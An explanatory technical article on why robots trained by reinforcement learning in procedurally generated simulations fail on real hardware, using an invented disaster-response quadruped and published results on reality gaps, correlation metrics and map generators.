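# Sim-to-real transfer failures in robots trained in procedurally generated environments, with a disaster-response navigation example

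## How robots are trained in generated worlds, and the rescue robot used as an example

Sim-to-real transfer means running a control program on a physical robot after training it in a computer simulation. Engineers use it mainly for robots that walk or navigate buildings on their own. It is also used outside the laboratory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo et al., 2024) lists ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics among the companies that report using learned control in their four-legged robots, for work including industrial inspection, delivery and rescue.

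The simulated worlds often come from a program as well, which uses rules and random numbers to generate thousands of arrangements of staircases, slopes, corridors and obstacles. The robot practises in these worlds before it touches a real floor, but none of them is the building it will later enter. Some robots cope with the difference, while others that did well in simulation stall, lose their way, walk into things or fall. Such a failure means a repair bill in an empty test hall, but in a damaged building with people inside it can injure someone or block an exit.

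A robot's *policy* is the learned program, in practice a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. A mobile robot may well have two. A locomotion policy moves the legs. A navigation policy sets the route and sends the locomotion policy commands such as a speed and a turning rate, on the assumption that the legs can carry them out. Some researchers train both together, as Tang and colleagues note. This helps on rough ground, where the best route depends on what the legs can manage.

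### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for them, and gradually shifts toward the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* to train a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to follow joystick commands. Their set-up is simple enough to examine part by part.

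At every time step the policy receives an *observation*, which for this robot is 45 numbers, including the rotation speed of the body, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the angle and speed of each of the 12 leg joints, and the joystick command. The robot has no camera, so it walks without seeing the terrain.

The policy's output is an *action*, here a target angle for each joint. A fixed control loop then turns each target into a motor torque. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, whose open-source toolkit the Canadian team adapted, give the rule:

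torque = k_p × (target angle − present angle) − k_d × joint speed

The k_p term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the k_d term damps the motion so the leg does not swing past it.

The simulator moves the world forward by one step and computes a *reward*, a single number. Naik and colleagues' robot earns reward for moving as commanded and loses some for slips, falls and high motor torques. The toolkit adds such terms up with a weight on each. Apart from a scale factor, its term for speed is

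exp(−|commanded velocity − actual velocity|² / σ)

which is largest when the robot moves exactly as commanded and shrinks toward zero as the error grows, with σ setting how quickly. People choose the weights, and the choice matters more than it may seem. A heavy penalty on torque can produce a robot that hardly moves, and a light one on falls can produce a reckless robot.

An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The simulator then resets the robot for the next one. As the robot gathers experience, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Naik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm in robotics that limits the size of each adjustment because large ones make training unstable.

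This training would not be practical with only one simulated robot. The team ran 8,192 copies in parallel on a consumer graphics card and completed 250 million steps in about 11 minutes. A single physical robot making 50 decisions a second, the rate Zakka and colleagues use for their walking policies, would need about 58 days of non-stop walking to collect as many steps. At that rate, each simulated copy collected roughly ten minutes of experience.

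The last step is to load the finished policy onto the physical robot. If the policy gets no further training on real data, the transfer is called *zero-shot*. A robot running a policy trained this way walked over concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand without falling.

Training times this short are only a few years old. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to walk on difficult ground in 20 minutes, and reported that earlier training runs had taken 12 to 120 hours. By late 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) had done much the same for humanoids, with all their joints under learned control, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*. The speed matters because the first attempt rarely works, and engineers won't repeat the process many times if each round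 takes a week. In each round, they deploy a policy, see the robot do something odd, trace it to a badly chosen reward or a mismatch between simulator and hardware, correct that, and train again from the start.

Navigation training follows the same scheme, with different observations, actions and rewards. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that observes a ring of distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor), the distance and direction to its goal, and its own most recent speeds. Its action sets its forward and turning speeds. The robot earns reward as it gets closer to the goal and loses reward when it comes too close to an obstacle. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides with something, or has taken 1,200 steps.

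### Why engineers train in simulation

The first reasons to train robots in simulation are cost and wear. Learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware, according to Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*. During that time the robot would wear out, risk a fall that destroys it, and need someone standing by to pick it up and restart it.

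For a rescue robot, danger is the stronger reason to train in simulation. The events that matter most are rare and destructive, and data from real operation contain few of them. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), which describes the company's simulation toolkit, argues that engineers can hardly reproduce high-speed collisions, hardware faults or unpredictable surroundings full of people on purpose, and that robots that learn from ordinary operation are badly prepared for them. In a simulator, a robot can fall through a weak floor ten thousand times if training requires it, which no real robot could do. The simulator also tracks the exact position of every object, which makes it easy to compute rewards and to find out afterwards what went wrong.

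All of these advantages depend on the training carrying over to the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy can reach a high score by exploiting errors in the simulator. Such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

### Generated worlds, varied physics and memory

*Procedural generation* creates training worlds from rules and random numbers instead of building each one by hand. Rudin and colleagues generated five types of ground for their robots: flat ground, slopes, randomly rough ground, separate obstacles, and stairs. Each type has a few numbers that set its difficulty, such as a step height between 5 and 20 cm or a slope of up to 25 degrees. For wheeled robots, generators lay out walls instead of varying the ground. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used four generators, which produce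 scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and maps assembled from tiles.

The *training distribution* is the range of worlds the generator produces, together with how often it produces each kind. If stairs appear in only one world out of a thousand, they are within the range, but the policy gets almost no practice on them. Jestel and colleagues set the frequencies explicitly for the policy trained on all four generators, drawing a quarter of the episodes from each.

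*Domain randomisation* varies properties of the simulator between episodes, such as friction, lighting or delay, so that the policy must cope with a range of conditions. The layout may stay the same while the floor becomes slippery or the motors weaker. Naik and colleagues trained one policy with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 and another with values between 0.6 and 1.0, then tested both on a real robot walking over a wet vinyl sheet. The robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the other. On carpet the two policies performed similarly. Domain randomisation overlaps with procedural generation, since a slope can count as terrain or as another simulator parameter.

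*Memory* is a policy's ability to use past observations. A single lidar scan shows the walls around the robot, but not whether the robot has been in this corridor before. The simplest remedy is to give the policy the last few sensor frames together. A recurrent network carries a summary forward from step to step, and a transformer can draw on a long stretch of past observations. Jestel and colleagues tested policies in a real maze-like course. With a policy that used three stacked frames, the robot drove into the same dead end twice and never reached its goal. With their recurrent policy, it tried that dead end once, looked briefly into another, and then went straight to the goal. They describe single runs, which illustrate how memory can help but don't measure how much it helps.

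### The reality gap and the performance gap

People often use "the sim-to-real gap" for two different things. Aljalbout and colleagues separate them, and the separation needs a little notation.

The robot's task is described as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. It has a set of states s (everything about the robot and its surroundings), a set of actions a, a rule T for how the state changes after an action, and a reward function R. It also has a sensor model O that turns the true state into what the robot observes, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sensors do not reveal the full state, the policy π chooses actions using an estimate of the state that it forms from past observations and actions.

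There are two such processes, one simulated and one real, which share the task but differ in T and O. For example, the simulated floor has the wrong friction, and the simulation has no dust to affect the lidar. The *reality gap* is the difference between the two environments in physics, sensing, actuation and system design. Aljalbout and colleagues measure its main parts by averaging the mismatch between simulated and real state changes, and between simulated and real observations, over the situations that occur in reality.

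How well a policy does in either environment is its *expected return*, the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average over an episode of T steps:

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T ]

Running the same policy in both environments gives two values, and their distance is the *performance gap*:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real world, and the performance gap is the difference in how well a given policy performs in each. The size of one does not determine the size of the other. A cautious walking robot may do equally well on simulated and real floors even if the simulated friction is quite wrong, while a robot that cuts corners closely may fail because a doorframe is a few centimetres out of place. A simulator cannot copy the world exactly, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that it does not need to, provided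 the policy tolerates the remaining differences.

A small performance gap does not by itself mean that a policy works well. With a simplified reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and no discounting, J is the success rate. Policy A succeeds in 95% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, a gap of 0.15. Policy B succeeds in 10% of both, a gap of zero. A robot that never leaves its starting point also has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising G, which, taken literally, would select B over A. A rescue team needs a high J_real, and can use the gap to judge how far to trust the simulator's forecast of it.

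The absolute value doesn't show the direction of the error. A simulator that predicts 65% when the real result is 80% has the same gap as the one for policy A, although underestimating is the safer error. In generated worlds, J_sim is also an average over the whole training distribution, whereas the rescue team faces one building. A poor result there may come from a bad simulator or from a kind of building that the generator rarely produced, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

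J_real is also hard to measure because the simulated reward often uses information that a real robot does not have, such as an exact record of every contact. Researchers therefore tend to report a success rate instead, though this has its own problem.

### The rescue robot

The following robot, building and figures are inventions, chosen so that one case can carry the argument from training to deployment.

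A four-legged robot weighing 50 kg is to search a partly collapsed apartment block. It carries a lidar and a depth camera, which records a distance for every pixel of its image. Its route is 60 m long and includes:

- six floor slabs of doubtful strength;
- three doorways;
- one flight of stairs.

The radio link fails beyond 25 m, measured along the route from the operator at the entrance. The robot has to cover the last 35 m, more than half of the route, with no one able to monitor or stop it, so its policy has to work well without supervision.

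The building contains holes in the floors, loose debris, dust, smoke, standing water and broken glass. People may be trapped inside, some under debris that the robot might try to climb over. Real sites look much like this. For example, *Lessons from Robot-Assisted Disaster Response Deployments* (Surmann, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2022) describes a burnt-out apartment block in Essen with loose rubble, dripping water, possibly unsafe floors and Wi-Fi that was good enough about 70% of the time.

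### Unfinished missions and harmful failures

A run is a *success* if the robot completes the route in the time allowed and does no damage. An *unfinished mission* is a failure in which the robot stops, gets lost or runs out of time without causing damage. A *harmful failure* is one in which the robot falls, collides, dislodges debris, injures someone or blocks a way out. The same hazard in the invented building can lead to either kind of failure.

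| Hazard | Unfinished mission | Harmful failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hole or weak slab | The robot refuses to cross and runs out of time | It falls through to the storey below |
| Loose debris | It turns back at the pile | It slips and brings the pile down |
| Dust or smoke | It halts because it cannot make out the floor | It walks on and hits a wall |
| Water or glass | It takes a puddle for a hole and waits | It takes a glass door for open space |
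| Lost radio | It stands in a side room, waiting for a command | It stands in the only doorway |
| Trapped person | It stops short and never reaches the rooms beyond | It steps on the person |

Suppose two robots each complete the route in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, one stops where it is and the other falls through a floor. They have the same success rate, but the robot that stops delays the team, which can send in a second robot or wait for better information. The robot that falls drops 50 kg onto any people or objects below.

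The 90% success rate doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. If an unfinished mission has a penalty of 1 and a harmful failure has a penalty of h, the average penalty per run is 0.1 for the stopping robot and 0.1 × h for the falling robot. When h is greater than 10, the falling robot has a higher average penalty than a robot that stops in every run. Leaving it outside would then be the better choice, despite its 90% success rate. Few people responsible for a building with survivors inside would set h as low as 10.

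The expected return J does not automatically fix this, because it only distinguishes between outcomes that the reward scores differently. Salimpour and colleagues give 30 points for reaching the goal and take away 30 for either a collision or running out of time. Leaving aside the step-by-step terms, each of the two 90% robots would score 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30 = 24. Apart from a small penalty near obstacles, this reward gives the policy little incentive to stop rather than crash. Equal penalties are a common starting point for research on indoor robots, and Salimpour and colleagues report that a large collision penalty can make a policy explore too little. However, equal penalties would be unsuitable for the final reward in the apartment block. The robot succeeded in 10, 10, 8 and 7 of ten trials on four real courses, and the results table does not show how many of the five failures were collisions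 and how many were time-outs.

Jestel and colleagues count goals reached, collisions and time-outs separately. The robot's reward is positive for reaching the goal, negative for a collision and zero for a time-out. The figures below are averaged over three training runs and come from simulated tests on 1,000 tile-based maps, which mix open areas, narrow corridors and scattered obstacles.

| Worlds the policy trained on | Success | Collision | Time-out |
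|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles only | 50.5% | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Mazes only | 41.9% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| All four generators | 93.2% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles succeeds more often than the one trained in mazes, but it also collides almost three times as often. A team that cared about damage would therefore rank the maze policy higher. Reporting collisions separately from success makes this difference visible, although a flat simulation counts a scrape and a crash alike.

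The pattern also appeared on a physical robot. Naik and colleagues walked their robot across the side of a slope in an indoor copy of lunar terrain, with ten trials for each policy. With the policy trained without domain randomisation, the robot fell in nine of the ten trials, within a couple of seconds of stepping onto the slope. With a policy trained on slopes, it either crossed or stopped partway and stayed there. The team suspects that the policy had learned in simulation to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. If so, the reward affected how the robot failed as well as how often, which designers can use. All the policies did about equally well on the flat part of the facility, so testing only on easy ground would not have revealed these differences.

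However, halting can be harmful. A robot that freezes in a side room leaves its mission unfinished, but one that freezes on the stairs or in one of the three doorways may also trap the people behind it. The logged velocity would be zero in both cases, so anyone scoring the runs also needs the robot's position. A run in which the robot completes all 60 m but brings down debris on the way counts as a harmful failure. Unfinished missions also matter in a search, because anyone in the rooms the robot never reached is still waiting for help. A team choosing between robots needs both the success rate and the rate of harmful failures, because a robot that always stops could seem safe but would find nobody.

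## Where a simulated building differs from a real one

To prevent these failures, an engineer must first find where the simulation is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list about twenty sources of error and, for most of them, give a symptom to look for on the real robot. This section covers the ones that matter most in rubble, using the invented 50 kg rescue robot and its 60 m route as an example.

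### The ground and the robot's body

**Contact and friction.** In a typical simulator, a foot touches the ground at a few points and holds as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × downward force

where μ is the friction coefficient. Real materials deform under load, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within one step. The symptom is unexpected slipping. Suppose the rescue robot trots with two feet on the ground, each carrying about 245 N. If μ is 0.8, a foot can push sideways with 196 N before it slips. On wet plaster dust with a μ of 0.3, the limit is 74 N, and a push that was safe in training makes the leg slide away.

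**Rigid bodies.** Most simulators treat the robot and everything around it as perfectly rigid. A rigid slab doesn't sag or crack, so the six doubtful slabs may be completely firm in training. A real damaged slab bends under 50 kg, so the foot meets the floor later and lower than it did in training, the body tips, and the next step lands harder. A weight applied suddenly bends an elastic beam up to twice as far as the same weight applied slowly, so a slab that supports the robot when it stands may fail when it trots.

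**Parameters.** A simulator needs a number for every mass, friction coefficient and stiffness. Engineers cannot measure some of these precisely, and others change over time. A wrong value typically makes the robot overshoot or undershoot. Engineers can tune the values to match recordings of a real robot, but several combinations may reproduce the same recording. For example, a block may resist a push because it is heavy or because the floor is rough. A simulator tuned on one debris pile can therefore match the measured resistance and still be wrong about whether the pile will topple.

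**Numerical integration.** Simulators advance time in small steps, and each step adds a small error that can build up over a long run. They can also miss collisions that happen between steps. At 240 steps a second, a foot swinging at 5 m/s moves about 2 cm per step, which is more than the thickness of many reinforcing bars. Unless the simulator checks the foot's path between steps, the simulated foot may pass through a bar that would trip the real robot.

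### Motors and batteries

Many simulators model motors as delivering the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or cap the commands. As a result, the real robot moves late or jerkily, especially at high speed.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, measured some of these effects on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They timed the messages to the motors and added a 5 ms delay to the simulation. They could not easily measure joint friction or the torque available at each speed without taking the robot apart, so they estimated these from its movements. The real robot ran four command sequences five times each, and simulated robots ran the same sequences. A search program then adjusted eight parameters until the simulated joint positions, joint speeds and actions had nearly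 the same statistical distribution as the real ones. The team did not compare the trajectories moment by moment, because small errors compound and make two runs diverge even when the model is good.

Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s after retraining with the new values. The one remaining mismatch was that the real robot swung its legs forward more slowly than the simulated one, because the model didn't include limits on power distribution.

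A motor produces less torque when the battery's voltage drops, as it does under heavy load. The voltage also depends on the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model these effects. Suppose the flight of stairs comes late in the 60 m, and lifting the body onto a step takes 90% of full torque. If the voltage has dropped by 15%, the motor can't supply that much, and the robot may fall down stairs that it climbed in every simulated run. Wear and heat also gradually loosen joints and weaken motors, so a robot no longer moves quite as it did when it passed its tests some months earlier.

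### Sensors

A simulated lidar sends out a ray and returns the distance to the first surface. A real beam also reflects off particles in the air, so the rescue robot can mistake a cloud of dust for a wall. It might then wait in front of the dust until time runs out, or turn aside onto a weaker slab. A real beam may also pass through glass, which the robot then registers as open space.

Simulators often add random noise to their measurements, typically with a fixed spread and independent from one reading to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors depend on the situation and persist over time. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the error by a factor of √n, so a policy with memory trained on such noise can learn to rely on the average. But a dust cloud that hangs in a doorway for ten seconds corrupts every reading in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove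 the error.

### Radio and safety software

Some differences are in software rather than physics. Many real robots have a routine that slows them to a stop when messages stop arriving, and simulations almost never include it. The rescue robot loses its radio link at 25 m. If the routine treats the lost link as a fault, the robot will stop there on every mission, with 35 m still to go and possibly in a doorway. Training can't prevent this, because the routine overrides the policy.

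A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each command from the policy and changes it if it would lead to a collision or a fall. It can cause similar trouble. When the policy commands forward motion and the filter holds the robot back, the policy receives a series of observations that never occurred in training. People are hard to simulate too. Simulated humans mostly follow fixed movement patterns, which are unlikely to include a trapped person grabbing the robot's leg.

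### How training finds a simulator's errors

Random errors in a simulator would be less of a problem if training ignored them. However, training tends to seek out the errors that pay. The simulated score of a policy π can be split into two parts:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

A policy's simulated score, J_sim(π), is its real-world performance plus e(π), the amount by which the simulator overrates it. The absolute value of e(π) is the performance gap. The learning algorithm raises J_sim, whether the gain comes from real performance or from e(π). Real skill becomes harder to improve as the policy gets better, while exploiting a simulator error may raise the score a lot with only a small change in behaviour. With thousands of simulated robots training for millions of steps, one will probably come across such an error by accident, and the reward then reinforces the behaviour that exploits it.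 Choosing the best of several finished policies by simulated score has the same bias, since the winner is more likely than the others to have a large e(π).

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that robots trained in Habitat, a popular simulator for indoor navigation, had learned to cut corners by sliding along walls. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games to make steering smoother. A real robot stops when its bump sensor touches the wall. The scoring also rewarded sliding, because the simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line ran through a wall. Some paths were therefore scored as shorter than the shortest possible path.

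The team measured how much this mattered by testing nine policies with different sensors and training settings. A small wheeled robot drove through a 6.5 by 10 m room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. The researchers scanned each arrangement in 3D and repeated the same routes in the scan. They completed 810 runs in total, and the 405 real ones took about 40 hours. Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

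### The sim-real correlation coefficient

To express how well a simulator predicts such differences, Kadian and colleagues introduced the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, or SRCC. If policy i scores x_i in simulation and y_i in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)² ]

This is the Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means policies with higher simulated scores also have proportionally higher real ones, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores help little in choosing between policies. The team computed it for the success rate and for SPL. For a successful run, SPL is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and for a failed run it is zero.

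| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

The researchers also tried eleven levels of random error in the simulated robot's movements. Predictions were best with no error, even though the error model came from measurements of the same type of robot. They suspect that the error model didn't fit the conditions in their room.

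The improvement is large, but the coefficients may be lower elsewhere because the team chose the settings and calculated the new coefficients with the same nine policies in the same room. Switching off sliding made the simulator a better test but left the policies, and so the robot's performance, unchanged. Among the three policies that used a colour camera, the one trained with sliding on had the highest real-world SPL, though its training noise also differed from that of the other two.

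A high SRCC can help a rescue team choose between policies, but it doesn't show how often they will succeed in a real building. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs and in 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones. The SRCC is a perfect 1, yet the simulator overstates every success rate by 40 percentage points. The team would need some real trials to correct this offset before forecasting real success. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the coefficient becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and recommends rank-based measures to check their order. The team could also calculate the SRCC for the rate of harmful failures, since a simulator may predict success well but predict falls poorly.

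Results in some recent simulators correlate closely with real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for robot arms picking up objects, and less certain figures for opening and closing things. None of these tasks involves walking on unstable ground.

### Does a more detailed simulator help?

Training in a less accurate simulator can produce a navigation policy that works better on a real robot, as Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. Their policies used a depth camera and sent speed commands to a four-legged robot once a second. Some were trained in a *kinematic* simulation, which moved the robot to where the command would take it, without simulating legs or forces. Others were trained in a *dynamic* simulation, which included a leg controller and calculated forces and contacts 240 times a second. Each policy was trained on eight graphics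 cards for three days.

The team then ran the policies on a real Spot in a furnished office lobby, with 15 runs for each row below. A close approach means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. Spot's own collision avoidance stayed on, set to 10 cm.

| Training simulation | Simulated success | Real success | Close approaches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic (Habitat) | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
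| Dynamic (iGibson, a second simulator) | 20% | about 67% | 12.9 |
| Kinematic (Habitat) | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simple simulation runs faster. In a longer comparison, the kinematic policy collected 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the dynamic policy collected 50 million in seven. Second, the dynamic policies adapted too closely to the details of their simulator. One trained for a smaller robot succeeded in 49.8% of runs in Habitat but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine.

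Spot's leg controller is proprietary, so the dynamic simulation, though detailed, had to use a different one. The experiment therefore cannot show how well an accurate dynamic simulation would have done. The speed advantage of simulating without full leg physics may also have shrunk, since Naik and colleagues trained their walking robot with those physics included in only minutes, though their simulation did not have to compute camera images.

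The result should hold when the policy only gives high-level commands, the robot's own controller carries them out reliably, and computing time is limited. Truong and colleagues say that learning to walk still needs detailed physics, and the gain in Spot's top speed from better motor models supports this. On rubble, the controller can no longer carry out commands reliably. A kinematic simulator moves the robot across a cracked slab as easily as across a lobby, so the policy would never learn that the slab is a hazard.

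More recent work keeps the simple simulator and corrects the part the policy depends on. In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded about 44 minutes of training data from a Unitree Go2 and fitted two small models to it. One predicts how far the robot really moves and turns after a command. The other predicts the speed the robot's software will report, which can differ from its true speed. They also gave the policy the last few speed readings. On two indoor courses, this policy reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials, while a policy trained with the simulator's standard motion rule did so in 4 of 20.

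The real trials changed all three things at once, so they don't show which one mattered. Qian and colleagues tested them separately in simulation with a wheeled robot. When the robot had no planned route to follow, its success rate was 71.7% with none of the changes, 73.3% with only the fitted motion model, and 81.7% with all three. Success fell to 53% when the team calculated the speed reading from the predicted movement, which gave the correct speed, instead of modelling what the robot's software reports. In the main simulated comparison, also without a planned route, collisions fell from 26.9% to 9.3% while time-outs rose from 1.9% to 9.3%. A rescue team would probably accept more time-outs in exchange for fewer collisions.

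For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that more realistic images improved success on real robots, though with little gain beyond a medium setting, and that accurate physics helped less. These results suggest focusing effort on what the policy directly senses or controls. For a policy that moves the legs, this means motors and contact, and for one that only steers, it means how the robot responds to a speed command.

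### Cameras, maps and training data

Policies that use camera images have a further problem, because simulated images look different from real ones. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared three designs for a wheeled robot that had to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six unfamiliar homes. The *end-to-end* design used one neural network to turn images into movements. The *classical* design built a map, labelled the objects on it, and explored the nearest unknown area. The *modular* design used the same kind of map, but a learned program chose where to look next. They tested each design in 60 real runs.

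| Design | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The last row combines two different policies. The end-to-end policy that reached 77% in simulation failed all ten of its runs in a real home, so the researchers deployed another version in the six homes, which had reached only 48% in simulation. Of the four versions they tried, the one that scored lowest in simulation performed best in reality, while the top scorer was among the worst.

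The map-based designs transferred well because a map of walls and labelled objects looks much the same in simulation and in a real building. Success rates were similar in both, but the causes of failure differed. Five of the modular design's six real failures came from the depth sensor, which the simulation treated as perfect, while most of its simulated failures came from flaws in the scanned buildings. In some real runs, the robot approached a doorway at an angle and noise in the depth readings made it appear blocked on the map, so the robot could not reach the room behind it. The rescue robot could have this problem at three doorways.

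The gap between simulated and real images has since become easier to bridge. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same end-to-end design on either simulated or real images. Both versions processed the images through a network pretrained on a wide range of vision tasks and kept fixed during training. The researchers then tested each version in 63 runs on a wheeled robot, over indoor routes of 5 to 25 m.

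| Training data | Samples | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.2 million | 44% |
| Simulated | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Simulated | 12 million | 75% |

Real data was better per sample, but simulation gave better results overall because more simulated data costs almost nothing and because the robot can practise differently there. In ordinary imitation, a policy copies an expert that always follows the shortest path, so it never learns how to recover from a mistake. In simulation, the policy can make its own mistakes while the expert supplies the right action for each situation. With 12 million samples each, the two methods scored 87% and 91% in simulation but 23% and 80% on the real robot, so a team that looked only at the simulated results would have seen almost no reason to prefer the second method.

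This finding shows that end-to-end policies trained on simulated images can transfer to the real world, but the task is easier than a search. Someone first has to drive the robot along the route to collect images for it to follow, which nobody can do in the collapsed apartment block.

### Sorting the mismatches

A team can turn all this into a working list. It starts with the robot's own recordings, by feeding the commands from a real run into the simulator and comparing the simulated states with the recorded ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the *offline replay error*:

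E = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_sim,t − s_real,t‖²

where T is the number of time steps and s_t is the state at step t. Short stretches work better than whole runs, since small errors build up. The replay finds errors only in situations the robot has already met, so the team also has to go through the site and ask what the simulator leaves out.

Each mismatch then gets a mark. If the team can measure it before the mission, it should model it. If the value is unknown but has a plausible range, it should randomise it in training. If the simulator can't represent it, or its value on the day decides whether the robot does harm, the robot needs a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches it during the mission and signals when conditions or behaviour leave the tested range. For the invented building, the list might look like this:

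| Mismatch | Mark | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Motor delay and torque limits | Model | Measures them on the robot and retrains |
| Stop routine when the radio fails | Model | Runs the same routine in the simulator and changes it if it halts the robot at 25 m |
| Battery voltage | Model, monitor | Measures torque at several charge levels and checks the voltage before the stairs |
| Floor friction | Randomise | Trains on a range that includes wet dust |
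| Dust and smoke | Randomise, monitor | Adds clouds that persist for many readings and watches for sensors that disagree |
| Loose debris | Randomise, monitor | Trains with blocks that shift and watches for movement underfoot |
| Strength of the six slabs | Monitor | Watches for sagging as each foot takes weight |
| A trapped person's behaviour | Monitor | Stops the robot when it detects a possible person |

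Design changes can alter some of the marks. Battery voltage moves out of the monitoring column if the team fits a battery with enough reserve, and a policy that works from a map instead of camera images removes most of the differences in lighting and texture. The slabs are likely to stay in the monitoring column, because training on slabs of random strength can teach the robot to step carefully but can't teach it which of the six will hold. The monitor has to detect sagging while the robot's weight is still on ground that has already held, so that the robot can step back.

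## Generating the layouts and hazards to train on

A team that knows where its simulator is wrong still has to choose which buildings to simulate. Its generator's rules limit what the robot can learn, because the robot gets no practice on hazards that the rules never produce.

### How a generator builds a map

Jestel and colleagues' four generators show the main techniques for making flat indoor maps. Each produces square maps 10 to 20 m on a side.

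The simplest generator scatters circles and polygons of random size at random positions, with a minimum gap between them so that the robot can always get past. The result resembles a hall full of furniture.

The maze generator uses Prim's algorithm. It starts from a grid of closed cells and marks one cell as part of the maze. It then picks a random wall between a marked cell and an unmarked one, removes the wall, marks the new cell, and repeats this until it has marked every cell. Exactly one path now joins any two cells, so a wrong turn leads to a dead end that the robot has to back out of. Finally, the generator removes some of the remaining walls to create loops.

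A third generator makes irregular networks of passages. It scatters points, deletes some, links the rest, and widens the links into corridors that meet at odd angles. It always keeps a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the remaining points, so that every part is reachable.

Wave Function Collapse is an algorithm that assembles a map from tiles. Each type of tile has a list of permitted neighbours. The algorithm fills one position, rules out every tile that no longer fits next to it, and repeats this until every position has a single tile. Jestel and colleagues use four sets of tiles, for scattered obstacles, labyrinths, warehouses and caverns.

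A thousand maps from any of these generators can look very different, but the floor is always flat and solid, and the robot can always reach its goal. New random numbers don't change this because the generator's rules fix both properties. A robot trained on such maps never encounters a goal it should give up on, but in the invented apartment block, debris may have completely closed one of the three doorways.

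Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, measured how serious such blind spots can be in video games. In Frogs, the player must cross roads and rivers. The researchers studied the game's five human-designed levels before writing a generator that could produce about 10²⁴ different levels at its highest difficulty. An agent trained on generated levels won 57% of the hardest ones but never won a human-designed level. In Solarfox, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Both generators could produce an enormous number of levels, so the number of possible levels alone does not explain the difference.

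### Training on one kind of map and testing on another

Jestel and colleagues studied the same problem in robot navigation. They trained one policy on each of four map generators and a fifth on all of them, each for 100 million steps. They then ran every policy on 1,000 new maps from each generator. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tile maps | Average |
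|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile maps | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
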